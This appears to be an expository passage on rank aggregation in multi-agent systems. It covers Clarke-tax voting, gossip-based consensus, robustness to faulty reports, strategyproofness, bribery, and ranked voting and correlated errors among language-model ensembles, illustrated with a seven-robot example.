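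Suppose that each of the seven robots values its first choice at 3 units, its second at 2, its third at 1 and its last at 0. The totals are then the Borda scores:

| Reports counted | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 13 | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| Without one A B C D robot | 10 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Without one B C D A robot | 13 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Without one C A B D robot | 11 | 13 | 10 | 2 |

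B wins. If either of the two robots that rank the options B C D A were absent, A would win by 2, so each of them pays a tax of 2. They still gain overall, because B is worth 3 to them and A is worth nothing. The other robots pay no tax.

Suppose a robot with the ranking A B C D exaggerates and reports a value of 5 for A instead of 3. A wins by 15 to 14, but the other six prefer B by 12 to 10, so the robot pays a tax of 2. It is left with 3 − 2 = 1 unit, whereas telling the truth would have given it B, worth 2, with no tax. In general, no agent can gain by lying. An agent's value minus its tax equals its own value for the winner, plus the others' total for the winner, minus the highest total that the others give to any alternative. The agent cannot influence the last term, and the rule maximises the sum of the other two when the agent tells the truth.

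The scheme has several weaknesses, most of which Ephrati and Rosenschein discuss. The tax has to leave the group, because an agent that expected a share of it would misreport to make the others pay more. They suggest giving it to agents outside the vote, possibly as a debt of future work. Coalitions can also cheat. If two robots that rank the options A B C D both report a value of 10 for A, A wins by such a wide margin that it would still win if either one were removed, so neither pays any tax.

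The outcome also depends on how agents calculate the value of each state. In one example, three agents want to stack blocks in different ways. If each agent values only states that fulfil its own goal, the group carries out one agent's goal and that agent pays a tax of 3. If each agent instead values a state as the value of its goal minus the cost of reaching that goal from the state, the group picks a state one move away from each of the three goals, and no agent pays a tax.

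Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996), in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, extended the scheme to agents that are built by different designers and need not reveal all their preferences. In *Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare*, the agents vote on one joint action at a time instead of on complete plans. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* lists two remaining drawbacks of the original scheme: the agents have no privacy, and one of them has to count the votes.

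### Reaching a ranking without a central computer

In the gossip method, no agent counts the votes. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* describes it for rules that score alternatives, such as Borda and Copeland:

1. Each agent turns its ranking into a list of numbers. For Borda, the list gives the place of every alternative. For Copeland, it has an entry for every pair, which is 1 if the agent ranks a above b and 0 otherwise.
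2. Two neighbouring agents, picked at random, exchange lists, and both replace their own list with the average of the two.
3. After many such meetings, each agent computes the scores from its own list and sorts the alternatives.

When two robots average their lists, the sum of all the lists stays the same, so every list approaches the average of the original ones. With Borda, each list gives the places of A, B, C and D in that order. A robot that ranks A B C D starts with (1, 2, 3, 4), and one that ranks B C D A starts with (4, 1, 2, 3). After they meet and average, both hold (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5). All seven robots approach 15/7 for A, 2 for B, 15/7 for C and 26/7 for D.

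A and C tie exactly, which causes a problem that a central computer would not have. The robots' lists only get close to the average, so some robots may put A slightly ahead and others C, however long they gossip. Copeland's rule avoids this problem because the share of robots that prefer one alternative to another always differs from one half by at least 1/14. Once the error in every entry is below 1/14, all robots count the same wins and can break the three-way tie alphabetically. Each robot could also run an exact solver for Kemeny's rule on its own list, since that rule needs only the pairwise shares.

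The paper proves that the average error falls exponentially. After t meetings, the expected Kendall tau distance between an agent's ranking and the correct output is, on average, at most

(n(n−1)/2) · γ/(k·r²) · e^(−λt/2).

Here γ is the sum of squared distances between the starting lists and their average, and r is how far a list can be from the average and still give the right ranking. The constant λ depends on the network and is larger when the network is better connected. For the seven robots using Copeland, γ is 6 and r is at least 1/14. If every robot can reach every other, λ is 1/3, and the bound drops below a tenth of a pair after 56 meetings. If the robots form a ring and each talks only to its two neighbours, this takes about 170 meetings. When there is an exact tie, as with Borda, r is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

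Experiments used up to 5,000 agents, with simulated rankings, people's rankings of sushi and votes from a Debian leadership election. The error fell exponentially on all four kinds of network tested, faster than the theoretical bound. Borda and Copeland converged at nearly the same speed, but Copeland messages are larger. For 100 alternatives, a Copeland list has 4,950 entries, compared with 100 for Borda. The method requires the network to stay connected, and an agent's first message reveals its exact ranking. Adding random noise to the messages would hide the ranking, but too much would change the result.

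### What one faulty agent can change

Suppose that one of the three robots with A B C D has a faulty sensor and reports C A B D. The majority for B over C shrinks from 5 to 2 to 4 to 3, and the majority for C over A grows to 5 to 2. The weakest arrow in the cycle is now the one from B to C, so the only Kemeny ranking becomes C A B D, and a different plan wins. The other rules react differently:

| Rule | Correct reports | One faulty report |
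|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A B C D | C A B D |
| Footrule | A B C D | C A B D |
| Borda | B, then A and C tied, then D | C B A D |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | B C A D | C A B D |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | the same |
| Squared Kemeny | B C A D | the same |
| Minimax | B C A D | the same |

The last two rules look stable here because the faulty report is a ranking that other robots also submit. They do badly when the report is extreme. If nine agents submit the same ranking of ten alternatives and a tenth submits its reverse, Kemeny, Copeland and Borda return the ranking of the nine. Squared Kemeny reverses 4 or 5 of its 45 pairs, because the result follows the tenth agent, who has a tenth of the weight, on about a tenth of the disputed pairs. Minimax reverses 22 or 23, because it ignores how many agents submit each ranking. But Borda can move an alternative down many places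 when a single report ranks it very low, as in the earlier example where one agent in ten pushed a Condorcet winner down to eleventh.

For Kemeny's rule, we can calculate how many faulty agents are harmless. Changing one report changes each majority margin by at most 2. A Kemeny ranking's lead over a rival is the sum of the margins on the pairs they order differently, counting margins that favour the rival as negative. So b faulty agents cannot make the rival win if the average margin on those pairs is more than 2b. For example, A B C D and C A B D differ on two pairs, with margins of 3 for B over C and −1 for A over C. The average is 1, so even one faulty agent may be able to make C A B D win.

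A more robust variant of Borda sorts the alternatives by their median place instead of their average place, because a few extreme reports cannot move the median far. But the median can leave alternatives tied. In the seven-ranking profile, A, B and C all have a median place of 2, with or without the fault.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* measures robustness by the smallest share of corrupted agents that can move the output by a given distance. Its lower bound on this share is weak for small groups. For the seven robots using Copeland, the bound is less than 5 percent, which is less than one robot. In a simulation with 3,000 agents and seven alternatives, where the corrupted agents held the reverse of the correct ranking, both Borda and Copeland withstood much more corruption than the bound guarantees. Copeland broke down at lower shares of corrupted agents than Borda early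 in the process but had smaller errors later.

These corrupted agents still averaged their lists honestly. A robot that goes back to its own starting list after every meeting is far more dangerous, because it keeps pulling the others towards that list until every robot holds a copy of it. A group that gossips therefore needs a way to detect robots that don't update, and the convergence theorems do not provide one.

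### Lying about one's ranking

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner from rankings, and can pick at least three different alternatives, either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets an agent get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to the Clarke tax, because that uses payments, but it does apply to picking the top alternative in a Kemeny ranking.

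Suppose the robots have dropped plan D, so that three rank A B C, two rank B C A and two rank C A B. The output is A B C, which puts the last choice of the B C A robots on top. If one of those two robots reports C B A instead, B's majority over C shrinks to 4 to 3, and A B C ties with C A B. If the program breaks the tie in favour of C, the robot gets its second choice instead of its last. If both report C B A, C beats A and B outright.

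Whether this counts as a gain depends on the robot's goal. If its goal is to make the whole output close to its own ranking, B C A, it has gained nothing, because A B C and C A B both differ from that ranking on two pairs. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies agents with this goal. A rule is *strategyproof* in this sense if no agent can bring the output closer to its true ranking, in Kendall tau distance, by reporting a different one. Kemeny's rule is strategyproof for up to three alternatives, with suitable tie-breaking, but not for four. In Lederer's example, five agents have the rankings A B C D, C D A B, D B A C, B C D A and A D C B. The rule outputs D A B C, which is at distance 4 from the fourth agent's true ranking, B C D A. If that agent reports C B D A instead, the output becomes C D A B, which is at distance 3 from its true ranking.

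Changing the rule does not help much. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule treats all agents alike and respects unanimous preferences when there are at least five alternatives and an even number of agents, or four alternatives and a number of agents divisible by 4. A computer settled the base cases by showing that a large logical formula has no solution, and the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem. The theorem does not cover odd numbers of agents, and such rules do exist for four alternatives and three or five agents. A companion result, which does apply to the seven robots, shows that with four alternatives and three or more agents, no strategyproof rule always returns the majority order when the majorities form a ranking. A strategyproof rule for the robots would therefore sometimes have to override the majority order even when there is no cycle.

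Kemeny's rule still offers a weaker protection, which Bossert and Sprumont (2014) define in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*. An agent cannot, by misreporting its ranking, change the output to one between the honest output and its true ranking. A ranking is between two others if it keeps every pairwise order on which they agree. Such an output would be better for the agent on some pairs and worse on none.

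Under Kemeny's rule, an agent cannot use a false report to move the output to another ranking between its true ranking and the honest output. Let v be the agent's true ranking, r the output when it reports v, and s another ranking between them, so that d(v, r) = d(v, s) + d(s, r). Since r was optimal with the honest report, the other agents' total distance to r is lower than their total distance to s by at least d(s, r). By the triangle inequality, a false report can favour s over r by at most d(s, r). It can therefore at best produce a tie, and only if r and s were also tied under the honest report, so a fixed tie-breaking order will choose r over s again.

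Athanasoglou (2016) calls this property weak strategyproofness. It does not protect against the lies above, because in both cases the honest output and the liar's true ranking put B above C, but the new output puts C above B. The agent accepts this loss to gain on other pairs.

Lederer also measures how much an agent can gain by lying. An agent's utility is the number of pairs on which the output agrees with its true ranking, and the *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which a lie can raise that utility. For ten alternatives, the ratio for Kemeny's rule is between 35 and 45. For Borda and other points rules it has no limit, because an agent that would get a utility of 0 by reporting honestly can sometimes gain by lying. The *Minimal Compromise rule*, which sorts the alternatives by the worst place that any agent gives them, has the lowest ratio in the comparison, 8 for ten alternatives.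 But under that rule one faulty robot can push any plan to the bottom, so a designer worried about both faults and lies has to decide which is more likely.

### Bribery, and whether hardness protects

An outsider might also pay agents to change their reports. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, consider a briber who has a budget and a target ranking, and agents who each have a price. They show that it is easy to decide whether the briber can bring the target's total distance to the profile below a given limit. A bribed agent should report the target, which removes that agent's distance from the total, so the briber has to choose agents whose total price is within the budget and whose total distance is large enough. This is the *knapsack problem*, which is easy here because no distance exceeds the number of pairs. The decision is also easy if the briber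 pays for single swaps of neighbours, since each useful swap lowers the total by 1.

A low total does not make the target the Kemeny ranking, however. Suppose that the target is C A B D, which has a total of 12 on the seven-ranking profile:

| Bribed robot | Total for C A B D | Total for A B C D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with B C D A | 9 | 9 | tie |
| One with A B C D | 10 | 12 | C A B D wins |

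The bribe that lowers the total more is the worse one, because the other also takes a supporter away from the rival. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that making the target optimal is coNP-complete when the briber can rewrite rankings. If the briber can delete alternatives instead, the problem is complete for a class that contains both NP and coNP. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) studied similar questions for judgment aggregation, in which a group votes on logically connected statements, such as "A is better than B".

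Some computer scientists see such hardness as protection, since it can keep a manipulator from finding a useful lie. This argument is weak for Kemeny's rule because much of the manipulator's difficulty is the group's own difficulty in computing the output. With a budget of zero, for example, the bribery question is whether the target is already optimal, which is coNP-complete to check. If the group can find its Kemeny ranking in seconds, a manipulator with the same solver can find out in seconds what a given lie would do.

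Even if manipulation is hard in the worst case, it may be easy in typical cases. With four plans, a dishonest robot that knows the other rankings can try all 24 possible reports. With a long list it can't try them all, but it can try the obvious ones, such as ranking its favourite's strongest rival last. Large margins are a better safeguard, because changing one report shifts each margin by at most 2. Secrecy also helps, because an agent that doesn't know the other rankings can't predict the effect of its lie and may harm itself. Plain gossip offers little secrecy, because each neighbour's first message contains its ranking.

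### Ranked voting among language models

When several language models answer a question, or one model answers it several times, the usual way to combine the answers is a majority vote. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) instead had a model answer each question eight times, each time ranking the possible answers from most to least likely. It then combined the eight rankings by the Borda count, by the average of 1 divided by the answer's place, or by *instant runoff*, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places until one answer has a majority. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over six sets of questions, covering common sense, school science, algebra, general facts, dates and scrambled words.

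| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |

All three ranked methods beat majority voting by 2 to 5 points. The gain was uneven, at about 1 point for Qwen on common-sense questions and 11 to 13 on dates. The choice among the three methods made little difference, though they can easily pick different winners on a close profile. On the seven rankings, reciprocal places pick A, Borda picks B, and instant runoff picks A if it removes C first and C if it removes B first.

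The voting rule may not account for all of the improvement. Ranking every option requires a model to consider each one, which could improve its first choice. A majority vote over the first choices in the ranked answers would separate the two effects. The models are also small, and most of their errors may be ones that stronger models no longer make.

The advantage is less clear when models discuss the question before they vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 different expert roles and changed only how the group reached its decision. Under the voting protocols, the copies discussed for three rounds and then voted, while under the consensus protocols they discussed until enough of them agreed on one answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes ranked voting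 in such discussions as adding up each answer's places in the rankings, which is the Borda count.

| Task | One model alone | Simple vote | Ranked vote | Majority consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 53.2 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 30.5 | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
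| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 27.8 |

Ranked voting beat a simple vote on only two of the six tasks. Most of the differences between the two methods were within the variation between runs, which was often 2 to 4 points. With only three voters, full rankings add little information. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, but the advantage of voting comes almost entirely from the murder mysteries and reading comprehension. On the multi-step questions, consensus and voting performed about equally well. Approval voting, in which each agent may vote for several answers, failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases because the agents often approved every answer.

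Model size may matter as much as the task. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion parameters or more, while voting worked much better for models with 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt whichever answer dominated the discussion, even when it was wrong, whereas voting kept their judgments separate.

Rankings seem to help more when they come from a judge that examines the answers. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared ways of choosing one answer from a set of eight, using 81,390 stored sets from 16,278 questions. Picking an answer at random was right 42.5 percent of the time, and majority voting was right 63.8 percent of the time. Rules that combined an answer's frequency with its place in a judge's ranking reached about 70.9 percent. Unlike majority voting,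 these rules could choose a correct answer even when a wrong one was more common.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The noise model behind Kemeny's rule assumes independent errors, but the errors of language models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Using more accurate models therefore does not necessarily produce a better consensus ranking.

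*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the best model can't be identified until the answers are graded. The study concludes that no rule could recover the missing answers from the votes alone. This is consistent with the gains from judge rankings, because a judge adds information that the votes lack.

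A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. If N agents are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) calls this the effective size of the group. Seven agents with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.5 independent ones, and even a million would be worth only about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the variance, which doesn't shrink to zero however many agents take part.

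Voting can work despite the correlation if the wrong answers are scattered. An open-ended problem may have hundreds of possible wrong answers, so the correct one can get the most votes even when fewer than half of the agents find it. The legal benchmark is the opposite case, with a few fixed options and an attractive wrong one.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how well such models predict real committees. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 language models on four benchmarks. They estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the questions, then predicted the committees' losses on the other half. Predictions that assumed independent errors explained 84 percent of the variation in losses, compared with 96.7 percent when the correlations were included. In their model, correlated errors can also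 change the best threshold for approval, so a simple majority is not always best.

One remedy is to treat related models as one voter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family. On some misleading questions, all five gave the same wrong answer and dominated the vote. The proposed method first combines the answers within each family, then lets the families vote. If the three robots that reported A B C D ran the same software, this method would count them as one voter. A would then lose to C by 4 to 1, and A would no longer come first in any Kemeny ranking, because B C A D and C A B D would tie.

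Another remedy is to choose voters that make different errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate models form the best group when their errors are independent. This need not hold when the errors are correlated. In one example, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 percent answers correctly, while a group averaging 81 percent fails because nearly all of its models are versions of GPT with the same error pattern.
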